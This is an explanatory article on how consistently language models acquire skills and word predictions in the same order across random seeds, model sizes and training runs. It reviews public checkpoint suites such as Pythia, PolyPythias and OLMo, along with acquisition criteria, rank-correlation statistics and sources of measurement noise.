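# Consistency of skill acquisition order across random seeds, model sizes and training runs

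## What does it mean for language models to learn skills in the same order?

The acquisition order of a language model is the sequence in which it gains skills during training. Partway through, a model may match verbs to their subjects correctly but still fail at simple sums, which it learns later or not at all. Researchers want to know how much of this order would recur if the model were trained again, made larger or trained on different text. They can study this because several groups now publish copies of their models saved at many points in training, though most developers publish only the final model.

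A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. Its predictions depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training adjusts. Model names often include the number of parameters. For example, Pythia-410M has about 410 million and OLMo-2 7B has about 7 billion.

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of training. The model reads an enormous collection of text and predicts each token from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. Each adjustment is a training step. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a family of models from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI for 143,000 steps. Each step used 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens,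 for a total of about 300 billion. Models learn skills such as forming plurals and doing arithmetic because these help with prediction, without being trained on them separately.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model's weights saved at one point in a training run. Researchers can run the same test on each checkpoint to see when the score rises. The acquisition time of a skill is the step or token count at which the model first meets a stated criterion, such as answering 80% of questions correctly. Ranking the skills by acquisition time gives the acquisition order of that run. How similar two runs' orders appear depends heavily on the criterion and on the statistic used to compare the rankings.

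Two runs of the same program on the same text still differ because training uses random numbers. The seed determines these numbers, including those that set the model's starting weights and the order of the text. It can also change where the text is split. As van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) explain in *PolyPythias*, the code behind the Pythia models shuffles whole documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so a new seed splits the text in different places and puts different documents side by side. Pythia runs also stop after 300 billion of the 334 billion tokens in their corpus, so runs with different seeds may leave out different documents.

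### Order, timing and outcome

The statement that models learn skills in the same order can mean that training runs share the order, that they share the timing, or that they all learn the same skills in the end. Suppose run A learns to copy a word at step 1,000, to form its plural at step 4,000 and to translate it into French at step 30,000. Run B learns the same skills in the same order, but at steps 2,000, 9,000 and 70,000. Run C learns to copy at step 1,000, to translate at step 4,000 and to form plurals at step 30,000, so it ends with the same skills as A but learns them in a different order. Run D learns to copy and form plurals at the same steps as A but never learns to translate.

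Runs that gain every skill at exactly the same steps must also share the order, but real timing matches only approximately, so skills learned close together can swap. If A learns plurals at step 4,000 and past tenses at step 4,200, a delay of 300 steps in plurals is enough to reverse them, and the change would barely be visible on a chart of the whole run. Skills learned far apart can keep their order even when their timing shifts a lot. Run D learns skills in the same order as A but doesn't learn all of them, so a study that ranks only the skills both runs learned will miss the most important difference between them.

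The pattern of runs A and B occurs in real models. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, compared models from several developers and found that the point at which a model reaches 50% accuracy on a task varies, but the order of the tasks is fairly regular.

The main ways runs can differ are in seed, size, training data and architecture, which is the design of the network. Changing the seed is the mildest test because it leaves the training recipe unchanged. Changing the size can change other things too. Biderman and colleagues gave their larger models lower learning rates (the learning rate governs how far the weights move at each step), from 10 × 10⁻⁴ at 70M parameters down to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ at 12B. Their larger models are generally deeper and wider, but the 410M model has 24 layers and the 1B model has 16. EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card lists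 only 1.2 million parameters outside the embeddings, the tables that convert between tokens and the network's internal vectors. By that count, which Biderman and colleagues recommend as the measure of size, the 410M model is about 250 times as large as the 14M model, rather than the 29 times their names suggest.

Comparisons between models from different developers are even harder to interpret, because a Pythia model and an OLMo-2 model, for example, differ in data, architectural details, batch size and seed.

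The order in which models learn skills matters to evaluators of dangerous capabilities, who would like to pause or inspect a training run before the model can, say, carry out a cyberattack unaided. One idea is to watch for a precursor task, an easier task on which success signals that the dangerous capability is near. This works only if models reliably pass the easier task first. Timing matters too, because the warning would come too late if a model gained both abilities almost together. Liu and colleagues propose a related use, checking whether a model in training is ahead of schedule or behind it. That would require models to learn skills at similar points in training, which their rankings don't establish.

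### The public checkpoint suites

Most of the evidence comes from a few checkpoint suites, which are public collections of models with many checkpoints each. Pythia is the most widely used, and PolyPythias extends it with more seeds. Karamcheti and colleagues trained the Open-GPT2 runs, which follow the design of OpenAI's GPT-2, in 2021 as part of the Mistral project. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analyzes those runs and adds the Parc models, which allow a comparison of three architectures. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the OLMo series, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes its third generation. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) presents a suite that researchers at the same institute built for comparing training datasets. The comparison by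 Liu and colleagues includes the models Amber and Crystal from LLM360, another open project.

| Suite | Sizes | Runs | Checkpoints | Training data | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | Eight, 70M to 12B | One per size on each of two versions of the data | 154 per run | The Pile (English text), 300B tokens | Data and data order, across all sizes |
| PolyPythias | 14M, 31M, 70M, 160M, 410M | Nine new seeds per size, beside the original run | 154 per run | The Pile, 300B tokens | Code and training settings within a size |
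| Open-GPT2 | 117M, 345M | Five seeds per size | About 600 per run | OpenWebText, about 210B tokens | Corpus and design within a size |
| Parc | 130M, 160M, 169M | Six seeds for each of three architectures | 73 per run | OpenWebText, about 2B tokens | Tokenizer; text at every step, for runs with the same seed |
| DataDecide | Fourteen, 4M to 1B | Three seeds on each of 25 datasets | Over 30,000 in all | Web text and mixtures, up to 100B tokens | Tokens per parameter; settings follow a formula |
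| OLMo-2 | 1B, 7B, 13B | One per size | For the 7B, from 1B to about 4T tokens | OLMo-Mix-1124 (7B) | Model family |
| OLMo-3 | 7B, 32B | One per size | All intermediate ones | Dolma 3 Mix, up to 5.9T tokens | Model family |
| LLM360 | Amber 7B, Crystal 7B | One each | About 20 of each in Liu and colleagues | Mostly natural language (Amber); more code (Crystal) | Size |

At any given step, every Pythia model from 70M to 12B has read exactly the same text in the same order, so differences between them cannot come from what they have read. But this also makes a shared order of learning harder to explain. If every size learns plurals before past tenses, the cause may be a general tendency of such models or the particular sequence of documents they all read. Only training on a second shuffle of the text can separate the two. There is also some doubt about comparisons with the 6.9B and 12B models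 because, according to Pythia Paths, an anonymous technical note, their configurations left out a value and their starting weights were drawn differently from the rest.

PolyPythias supplies the missing data orders, ten at each of five model sizes. However, each new seed changes both the starting weights and the data order, so if one run learns a skill late, the main suite cannot show which of the two was responsible. Six further 160M models can help separate these effects. EleutherAI's *PolyPythias* release list shows that three differ from the original only in the data seed and three only in the weight seed, and EleutherAI states in its *pythia-160m-seed1* card that they are meant for studying the two effects separately. Three runs of each kind at a single size could reveal a large effect, but they would probably miss a skill that one run in ten fails to learn.

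At the two smallest sizes in PolyPythias, 14M and 31M, the original run ("seed 0") may have been trained on different data from the other seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues describe the runs as sharing the same data, but EleutherAI lists seeds 1 to 9 at these sizes beside an original run on the deduplicated Pile, a version without near-copies of the same document. That version holds only 207 billion tokens, so a model reads through it about one and a half times. Pythia Paths traces the published scores of seed 0 at both sizes to these deduplicated models, which kept the ordinary names until February 2026. If so, van der Wal and colleagues' measure of agreement between seeds at these sizes reflects differences in data as well as seed, because it compares each run with seed 0. Their results at 70M, 160M and 410M do not have this problem.

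Claims that models from different suites learn a skill at the same time have to measure time in tokens rather than steps, because the number of tokens per step varies between suites. A Pythia step covers about 2 million tokens, while an Open-GPT2 or Parc step covers about half a million. An OLMo-2 7B step covers a little over 4 million, calculated from two papers. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) gives roughly 4 trillion tokens for the model's main pretraining phase, and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) lists its last numbered checkpoint as step 928,646.

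The Parc models have the cleanest design available for comparing architectures. In each of six runs with different seeds, a transformer (the standard design, which uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens), a Mamba model (a state-space network) and an RWKV model (a modern recurrent network) read the same sequences at the same steps. But by the same conversion from steps to tokens, the full run of 4,000 steps covers only as many tokens as Pythia's first 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues found that accuracy on their multiple-choice tasks improves mostly after step 1,000. The Parc models are therefore useful for studying the earliest learning, chiefly of word statistics, and hardly at all for studying the tasks that evaluators test.

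The Open-GPT2 runs are much longer, at 400,000 steps, and have the densest record of any suite with several seeds. The models come in two sizes, which Van der Wal and colleagues give as 124M and 355M. One of the five medium-sized runs has a known fault, so Michaelov and colleagues dropped that seed at both sizes and kept the other four. The MultiBERTs, an older multi-seed suite, has 25 finished runs but intermediate checkpoints for only five. Its models are BERT-type encoders, which fill in masked words rather than predict the next word.

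Checkpoint spacing limits what any suite can show about order. Pythia has a checkpoint at step 0, one at each power of two from step 1 to step 512, and then one every 1,000 steps. Van der Wal and colleagues cite earlier work that places the formation of many internal mechanisms between about 2 and 10 billion tokens, or steps 1,000 to 5,000. These include induction heads, parts of the network that continue a pattern which has already occurred in the text. Only five Pythia checkpoints fall in that window, so skills that emerge there will often first appear at the same checkpoint. Dahiya and Blondin (2026) released *pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, another 160M run with a checkpoint every 50 steps from step 100 to step 3,000 and every 200 steps from there to step 10,000. That puts 51 checkpoints in the same window. From step 2,000 onward, the run's loss (its average prediction error) on unseen text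 stays within 0.056 of the loss of the 160M Pythia model trained on deduplicated data. At step 1,000 the two differ by 0.287, which hints that timing may differ most when learning is fastest.

The OLMo models pose a different difficulty because their training data changes partway through. Ettinger and colleagues trained OLMo-3 first on general text, then on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general knowledge, and finally on a set with many long documents. A skill that appears just after one of these switches may appear then because of when the developers changed the data. For the 32B model, they also ran the second stage twice in parallel and merged the results, so the later checkpoints do not all come from one continuous run. The first stage is therefore better for comparison, and Liu and colleagues used only the first trillion tokens of each run.

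### Many seeds or large models, but not both

The suites with many seeds contain only small models. The largest size with ten public runs is 410M, and two of those runs, seeds 3 and 4, had sudden spikes in training loss, which leaves eight ordinary runs. In the suites with larger models, each Pythia size from 1B up has one seed per version of the data, and the OLMo and LLM360 models are also single runs. Larger multi-seed experiments have been run, but their checkpoints are not public. For example, van der Wal and colleagues mention ten runs of the Llama-2-7B design, each on 210 billion tokens, which Madaan and colleagues trained in 2024 and studied at 21 checkpoints.

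DataDecide includes 75 complete training runs at 1B parameters, three on each of 25 datasets, with each seed changing both the starting weights and the order of the data. These runs make it possible to test whether a new seed or a new dataset changes the order of skill acquisition more, at over twice the size of the largest PolyPythias models. Accuracy at 1B can vary between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points on most tasks for some datasets. At the 13 smaller sizes, the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the planned compute, so skills that appear late are visible in only one run. Every model trains on 100 tokens per parameter, which gives the 1B models 100 billion tokens (a third of a Pythia run) and the 4M models well under one billion. Magnusson and colleagues built the suite to predict which dataset makes the best model and did not rank skills by acquisition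 time, so comparing the order across runs would require further analysis of the checkpoints.

Releases in 2026 have mostly added detail rather than larger models. They include the dense 160M run and checkpoints from a set of controlled 31M runs, which accompany *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of how models convert their internal states into predictions. In November, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) still compared pairs of seeds at five Pythia sizes, using the same small models that researchers have had since PolyPythias. None of the suites described here includes a second run on the same data for a model larger than 1B.

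Because of this gap, agreement between large models is stronger evidence than disagreement. If OLMo-2 7B and Amber learn a set of tasks in the same order despite differing in seed, data and design, then none of those differences can matter much for that set. If their orders differ, any of those differences could be the cause, and the seed can't be ruled out because neither run has a public repeat. Single runs are least able to show whether every run learns a skill at all. If half of all seeds never acquire a skill, a single run will make it look as if models of that size either all have it or all lack it.

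## How is the order of learning measured and compared?

To compare the order in which two models learn, researchers choose a set of tasks, test every checkpoint on each task, and often smooth the resulting curves. They then use a criterion to assign each task an acquisition time, rank the tasks by that time within each run, and measure how well the two rankings agree. Some of these choices can reverse the order of two skills even when the models are unchanged.

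### From tasks to learning curves

Liu and colleagues built their rankings from 91 tasks, of which 53 are simple (such as turning "run" into "running") and 38 are composite (such as turning "run" into "RUNNING"). They count an answer as correct only if it matches the expected text exactly. Grammar studies often use minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one grammatical feature. The model passes if it assigns the higher probability to the grammatical sentence, so guessing scores 50%. Studies of word learning usually record surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. In base two, a word with a probability of 1/8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and lower values mean better predictions.

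Some developers screen their tasks before using them. *Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026), which trained a small Hindi model, measured how much each benchmark score jumped between successive checkpoints and how closely it rose with the training step. It dropped benchmarks whose scores were noisy or did not rise consistently with training. This makes sense for monitoring progress, but it could bias a study of acquisition order, because runs may differ most on the erratic tasks.

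The scores for one task at successive checkpoints form a learning curve, which is rarely smooth. Chang, Tu and Bergen, in *Characterizing Learning Curves During Language Model Pre-Training*, trained five GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters each and recorded the surprisal of a million tokens at 222 checkpoints per run. They fitted each curve with a generalized additive model, a smoothed chain of 25 straight segments that can go up as well as down. An earlier method fits a single sigmoid, an S-shaped curve with one drop. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that a single sigmoid fits poorly because a word's surprisal tends to level off partway, at about the value expected from the word's overall frequency. A double sigmoid, with two drops, fits better. A fitted curve that misses the plateau can place the halfway point of learning at the wrong training step.

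### Absolute and relative thresholds

Acquisition time can be defined as the first checkpoint at which a model's score on a task passes a threshold. An absolute threshold, such as 50% or 80% accuracy, is the same for every model. A relative threshold is a fraction of the model's own best score on the task, such as half.

The two can give opposite orders. Suppose a model has these accuracies on two tasks at four checkpoints:

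| Task | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 | Checkpoint 3 | Checkpoint 4 | Half of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.475 |
| Y | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.26 |

With an absolute threshold of 0.5, the model learns X at checkpoint 3 and Y at checkpoint 4. With a relative threshold of half its maximum score on each skill, it learns Y at checkpoint 2 and X at checkpoint 3. Y comes first under the relative threshold only because the model never gets very good at it, so half its maximum is a low score.

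Chance performance can also affect the order. If Y is a multiple-choice test with four options, a model that has learned only to reply with one of the options would score about 0.25, almost enough to pass the relative threshold of 0.26. Researchers could instead place the threshold halfway between chance and the maximum. This would raise Y's threshold to 0.385, which the model reaches only at checkpoint 4. If chance performance on X is zero, X would then come first again.

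Liu and colleagues prefer absolute thresholds because a weak model can reach half of its own poor best score early without being able to do the task. Their models also agree much less on the order under relative thresholds. But absolute thresholds mix the timing of learning with how well the model eventually does. If a model started to improve on every task at the same step, and improved on each in proportion to its final score, it would reach half of its final score on every task at the same moment. It would still cross an absolute threshold earlier on the tasks with higher final scores. Two models could therefore share an order only because the same tasks are hard for both. Absolute thresholds are still more useful for an evaluator who wants to know when a model can do something. Relative thresholds are better for studying when learning happens, provided the model eventually learns the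 task.

### The age of acquisition of a word

Studies of word learning use a separate criterion, adapted from research on children. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) defines a child's age of acquisition for a word as the earliest age at which the probability of producing it is at least 0.5. This criterion is absolute because the threshold is the same for every word.

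In *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021), Chang and Bergen adapted the idea for 611 words from a standard checklist of children's vocabulary. They defined a word's age of acquisition in a model as the training step at which its smoothed surprisal has fallen halfway from chance to the model's lowest value for that word. They expressed the step as a base-10 logarithm, which leaves the ranking unchanged. The work on children also uses a 50% threshold, but here the criterion is relative, because the lowest value differs between words and between models.

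Halfway in surprisal is also far from halfway in probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, chance surprisal is about 15.6 bits. If the model eventually gives a word a probability of 1/16, or 4 bits, the halfway point is 9.8 bits, which is a probability of about 1 in 900. If the lowest surprisal it reaches for another word is 12 bits, that word counts as acquired at a probability of about 1 in 14,000.

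Chang and colleagues found that this can make tokens the model never learns appear to be learned early. They examined 122 tokens that were among both the earliest 1% by age of acquisition and the 1% hardest to predict from the four preceding tokens. For 96% of them, surprisal never improved on chance by more than 5%. Most reached their minimum surprisal within the first 1,000 steps, after which it rose. Ages of acquisition are therefore most trustworthy when researchers also report the final surprisal, so that readers can distinguish tokens learned early from those never learned.

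### Comparing two rankings

The most common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rho. For n skills without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a skill's rank in one run and its rank in the other. Kendall's tau counts pairs of skills instead:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2),

where C is the number of pairs that both runs learn in the same order and D is the number that they learn in opposite orders. Both measures are 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and about 0 for unrelated ones. Neither depends on timing.

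Because rho squares the differences in rank, it falls sharply when a skill moves a long way. Suppose one run learns five skills in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another in the order 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. The runs agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs, so tau is 0.6, and rho is 0.8. If the second run's order is instead 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, the runs agree on six pairs and tau falls to 0.2, while rho falls to 0.

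Tau is easier to interpret, because without ties the share of pairs in the same order is (1 + τ)/2. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, derive this relation for rankings of training datasets, and it holds for rankings of skills too. Most studies report rho, which converts to a share only with an extra assumption. If the acquisition times in the two runs follow a bivariate normal distribution, perhaps after stretching the time scale, the large-sample formulas that Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, set out give

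r = 2 sin(πρ/6), τ = (2/π) arcsin r, share = (1 + τ)/2,

where r is the ordinary correlation between the underlying times. A rho of 0.81, the average that Liu and colleagues report for pairs of models at an absolute threshold of 80%, corresponds to an r of 0.82, a tau of 0.62 and a share of about 81%. So a pair of models would disagree on the order of about one pair of skills in five. A rho of 0.53 corresponds to about 68%. Since unrelated rankings agree on 50% of pairs, a rho of 0.53 is less impressive than it sounds.

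These shares are approximate because real acquisition times often cluster and don't follow a normal distribution. Xu and colleagues also give limits on the share that hold for any large set of rankings without ties. Under these limits, a rho of 0.81 could correspond to a share from 69% to 94%, and a rho of 0.53 to a share from 52% to 84%. Researchers could avoid this uncertainty by reporting the share directly.

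Statistical significance adds little here, because even weak agreement between two rankings can be significant. When two rankings of n tasks are unrelated, rho varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(n − 1), or about 0.11 for 91 tasks. A rho of 0.35 would therefore be highly significant, even though by the same conversion the two runs would order almost four in ten pairs of tasks differently.

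### What distorts a ranking

Skills that first appear at the same checkpoint are tied, so widely spaced checkpoints produce more ties. Liu and colleagues had about 20 checkpoints per run for 91 tasks, which made many ties unavoidable. In the simplest version of tau, tied pairs count neither for nor against agreement, and other versions adjust for them in different ways. To test whether a composite task follows its parts, Liu and colleagues require only that the parts emerge no later than the composite, so a tie counts in favor of the expected order. Chang and colleagues reduced the problem by saving checkpoints every 100 steps at first and gradually widening the gap to 25,000 steps, since models change fastest early in training.

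**Skills never learned.** A skill that never passes an absolute threshold has no acquisition time. Liu and colleagues tie all such tasks for last place, as if the model had learned them just after the run ended. This can raise rho considerably. Suppose two runs learn the same 12 of 20 skills in unrelated orders and both fail on the other eight. Their expected rho is 0.77, all of it due to the shared failures. The tie also treats a skill that the model would have learned with a little more training the same as one it would never have learned. Leaving these skills out of the ranking would hide the failures.

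**Small test sets.** Liu and colleagues used tests of 5 to 1,000 questions. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a task is 40%. On a ten-question test, it has a 37% chance of scoring 50% or more. If it takes the test at five checkpoints and the results are independent, the chance that at least one score reaches 50% is about 90%. With 1,000 questions, this would almost never happen. Because the acquisition time is the first checkpoint above the threshold, noise tends to make the model appear to learn a task earlier than it did. Liu and colleagues therefore also tried a stricter rule, requiring a score above the threshold at three consecutive checkpoints.

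Small tests can also make agreement look too high. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) divides the noise in a test score into data noise, which comes from the selection of questions, and prediction noise, which comes from variation in a model's answers to the same question. Prediction noise differs between runs and lowers their agreement. But runs usually share the same data noise because they take the same test. If a test has only ten questions and they happen to be easy, every run will seem to learn the task early, even if the runs learn the broader skill at different times. Testing each run on different questions would reveal this problem.

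Exact-match scoring gives a model credit only if every token of its answer is right. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability 0.5, and the tokens are independent, it gets the whole answer right 3% of the time. At 0.7 per token it does so 17% of the time, and at 0.9, 59%. Steady progress on single tokens therefore looks like a long failure followed by a sudden success. Exact-match scoring could also affect the order in which skills appear, because tokenizers often split capitalized or reversed words into more pieces. A composite task that asks for "GNINNUR" may come later than one that asks for "running" partly because its answer has more tokens.

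A continuous measure avoids much of this. Heineman and colleagues compared the usual scores with bits-per-byte, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the spread between different models with the fluctuation between checkpoints of one model. For 1B models, switching to bits-per-byte raised the ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. But a model can improve steadily in bits-per-byte long before it can solve a single problem, so an acquisition time on this scale means something different. A continuous measure also doesn't remove every sudden difference, since seeds still fall into two groups on some skills.

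A wide spread of difficulty can make rho high even if two runs agree on little beyond which skills are easy and which are hard. If both runs learn ten easy skills before ten hard ones, but their orders within each group are unrelated, the expected rho is 0.75. With four groups of five skills, learned from the easiest group to the hardest, it is 0.94. A study that includes both copying a word and solving multistep arithmetic problems will almost certainly find a high rho, but that would be very little evidence that the order of neighboring skills is stable. Calculating rho separately within groups of similarly difficult tasks would be a much harder test.

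### Noise between checkpoints and between seeds

Recent work has measured how noisy benchmark scores are. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) reports Kendall's tau between a model's score and its training progress, which would be 1 if the score rose at every checkpoint. For a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, tau was 0.71 on the Chinese knowledge test CMMLU but only 0.24 on the reading test RACE and 0.07 on the competition problems in MATH. If no two scores were equal, a tau of 0.07 would mean that the later of two checkpoints scored higher only 54% of the time. When scores are this noisy, chance largely determines which checkpoint is the first to pass a threshold.

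Wang and colleagues reduced the noise by averaging the weights of four successive checkpoints and testing the merged model. Tau rose to 0.75 on RACE and 0.39 on MATH but fell slightly on the knowledge test MMLU. For tasks where the model writes out an answer, they also recommend pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. Both methods can change acquisition times. Merging blurs the timing by combining several points in training, and pass@k is a much easier criterion to meet than success on a single attempt. For example, a model that solves a problem on 20% of attempts has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in 16 independent attempts.

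Large models are rarely trained with a second seed, so it would be useful to estimate differences between runs from fluctuations within one. Heineman and colleagues tested this by training twenty 1B-parameter models, ten with different starting weights and ten with different data orders. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more over the last checkpoints of a run also varied more between runs, with an R² of 0.82 for starting weights and 0.86 for data order (1 would be a perfect linear relationship). Researchers with a single run can therefore get a rough idea of which tasks have unreliable scores, but they can't tell from these fluctuations whether another run would learn the tasks in a different order.

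Average scores over many tasks tend to be stable across seeds. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), three ordinary pretraining runs of a 3B model averaged 54.3%, 54.0% and 54.5% on a set of tasks, a spread no larger than the standard deviation between checkpoints. *ReScraper* (2026) reports results for a 400M model trained with five seeds on each of two datasets. Mean scores on a combined benchmark were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of about 0.004, so scores varied less between seeds than between datasets.

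Individual skills vary more, which matters because they are what researchers rank. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) compares three seeds on 34 grammatical phenomena under 96 training configurations, using a learning score based on accuracy. The median gap between the highest and lowest seed was only 0.020, but in a tenth of cases it was 0.160 or more. The largest gaps tended to occur where accuracy was relatively low, such as one phenomenon with a mean accuracy of 75%. Such partly learned skills are the most likely to be near a threshold. Fine-tuning, a shorter phase of training after pretraining, can also be sensitive to the seed. On a test of 1,000 questions, *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that variation between fine-tuning runs was about twice the sampling error of 3.4 percentage points.

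The same amount of noise in test scores shifts a skill's acquisition time more when the learning curve is less steep at the threshold. If accuracy rises by one percentage point every 1,000 steps, an error of two points moves the acquisition time by about 2,000 steps. If accuracy rises ten times more slowly, the same error moves it by about 20,000 steps, enough to move the skill past many others in the ranking. Skills that models learn abruptly should therefore have more reliable positions than skills they learn gradually, even when the test scores are equally noisy.

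## Do different runs learn to predict words in the same sequence?

Runs with different seeds learn to predict words in broadly the same order, mainly because they all learn common words before rare ones. They agree much less on the order of words with similar frequency. Models of many sizes and several designs also learn word statistics in the same order, starting with the frequency of single words, but this doesn't establish that they learn skills such as arithmetic in the same order.

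### Common words first

Research on this question began with *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, in which Chang and Bergen tracked when four language models learned 611 words. They trained all four on the same books and Wikipedia articles. Two, GPT-2 and an LSTM (an older type of recurrent network), predict each word from the words before it. The other two, BERT and a bidirectional LSTM, also use the words after it. In each model, a word's frequency in the training text, on a log scale, explained 91% to 94% of the variation in when the model learned it, compared with about 1% in children.

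Eighteen of the 611 words, including "the", "and" and "she", were among the first 5% that each of the four models learned. Seventeen, including "giraffe", "popsicle" and "zebra", were among the last 5% for each model. Each 5% is about 30 words, so the models shared more than half of each group. If their orders had been unrelated, the expected number of shared words in each group would have been 611 × 0.05⁴, or about 0.004. But all the shared early words were among the most common 3%, and all the shared late words were among the rarest 15%, so the overlap could be due to word frequency alone.

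### Five runs on reshuffled text

Chang and Bergen had only one model of each design, so they couldn't isolate the effect of the seed. Chang and colleagues were able to isolate it by using five GPT-2 runs that differed in their starting weights and in the order of the training text. Each run took a million steps and covered 33 billion tokens, or about six passes through 5.1 billion tokens of web text. They tested the models on ten tokens from each of 100,000 passages that the models had not seen. They treated each token in its context as a separate item, so the word "bank" could have a different age of acquisition each time it appeared.

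They calculated four measures for every token and correlated each measure between runs. The correlations ranged from 0.652 to 0.978:

| Measure for each token | Correlation between runs |
|---|---|
| Final surprisal (average over the last quarter of training) | 0.98 |
| Age of acquisition | 0.84 |
| Forgetting (the sum of all rises in the smoothed curve) | 0.79 |
| Fluctuation between checkpoints in the last quarter | 0.65 |

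The runs were more consistent in how well they eventually predicted a token than in when they learned it. If the ages of acquisition follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.84 means two runs would learn about 82% of token pairs in the same order.

Most of this agreement comes from token frequency. Chang and colleagues found that frequency explained 76.3% of the variance in age of acquisition, averaged over the five runs. Adding five more features, including the token's part of speech and how predictable it was from the four tokens before it, raised the figure only to 78.1%.

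These figures allow a rough estimate of how well the runs agree on tokens of the same frequency. Set the variance of the ages within one run to 1. The part that two runs share is 0.84, and the other 0.16 is specific to each run. If the specific parts are independent, averaging five runs shrinks them to 0.16/5, which leaves a total variance of about 0.87. Frequency explains 76.3% of that, or about 0.67. Subtracting this from both the shared part and the total for one run gives

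(0.84 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) ≈ 0.52.

So the ages at which two runs learn each token would still correlate at about 0.5 after allowing for frequency. Given two equally common tokens, a second run would learn them in the same order as the first about two times in three. That is better than chance, but the seed would still have a large effect on the order.

The early part of the sequence is also more reproducible than the late part. The later a token was learned, the more its learning curve tended to differ between runs, with a correlation of 0.43.

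Chang and colleagues also compared whole learning curves by measuring the distance between the smoothed curves. A typical token's curve in one run was closer to the same token's curve in another run than to 99.93% of other tokens' curves, though with a million curves, about 700 were closer still. This distance also depends on the height of the curve as well as its timing. Final surprisal was almost identical across runs, so two curves for the same token could be close even if the runs learned it at rather different times. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore better evidence for a shared order.

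Some tokens appear to be learned early but are never learned, which complicates both comparisons. They may explain the odd regression result that, after allowing for frequency, tokens that are easy to predict from the four tokens before them seemed to be learned slightly later than hard ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that the models never learn many of the hard tokens. Tokens that no run learns can also make the runs appear to agree more than they do, because all five may place such a token near the start of the sequence.

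The order also depends on what counts as knowing a word. Average surprisal measures how well a model predicts "dog" where it occurs, but not whether the model also gives "dog" too much probability where it doesn't belong. Ficarra, Cotterell and Warstadt (2025), in *A Distributional Perspective on Word Learning in Neural Language Models*, compared nine measures on 305 words. Some of the measures use contexts where the word is absent or compare the model's probabilities with those of a much larger model. They trained GPT-2 models with three seeds on each of three datasets, and defined a word's age of acquisition as the point in training when its score settled down. For most pairs of measures, these ages correlated weakly or negatively. In the models trained on the largest dataset, word frequency explained 61% of the variation in age under the usual surprisal measure, but only 6% under a measure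 that used contexts where the word was absent. Runs that learn words in the same order by surprisal therefore may not do so by other measures.

### Sudden changes at the same point in training

The surprisal of a single token can change abruptly even while the model's average loss falls smoothly. Chang and colleagues examined 269 tokens that their models predicted very well in the end but had badly forgotten at some point. For 92% of these tokens, surprisal jumped by more than 2.5 bits before falling again, meaning the token's probability dropped to less than a fifth of its earlier value. These rises and falls often came at similar points in all five runs, as with the ending "lane" in "fastlane", the name of a software tool.

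A jump like this, at about the same step in all five runs, is unlikely to come from the text being read at the time, because each run read the documents in a different order. A document that one run read at step 50,000 would usually appear at a different step in the others. The documents were also shuffled, so the mixture of text didn't change during a run. The remaining explanation is that something about the model itself had changed by that step in every run. Chang and colleagues conclude that models can learn some things only after learning others, or at least only after reaching a particular state.

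This is strong evidence against chance and the influence of particular documents as explanations, but weaker evidence that one skill depends on another. The five runs used the same training recipe, so a change in the learning rate could in principle affect the same tokens at the same step in each run. Learning to predict a token might also require a certain amount of practice without requiring any other skill first. Practice alone is a poor explanation for the rises in surprisal, because it should improve predictions, but a general change in how the model predicts words could make some predictions worse.

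Chang and colleagues point out that runs can share a learning order without later skills depending on earlier ones, because previous work found that models can improve on several grammatical abilities in parallel from the start of training. A direct test of dependence would be to prevent a model from learning the supposed prerequisite and check whether the later skill still appeared.

Training on shuffled text also doesn't show what would happen if the mixture changed during the run. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports training Pythia models on text that was either in random order or sorted by one of three measures of linguistic difficulty. A hidden Markov model, a statistical method that divides a run into a sequence of underlying states, gave the same sequence for all four orderings, although sorting changed the share of the run spent in each state. These states are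 broad phases of training, so the result doesn't show that the models learned individual words in the same order.

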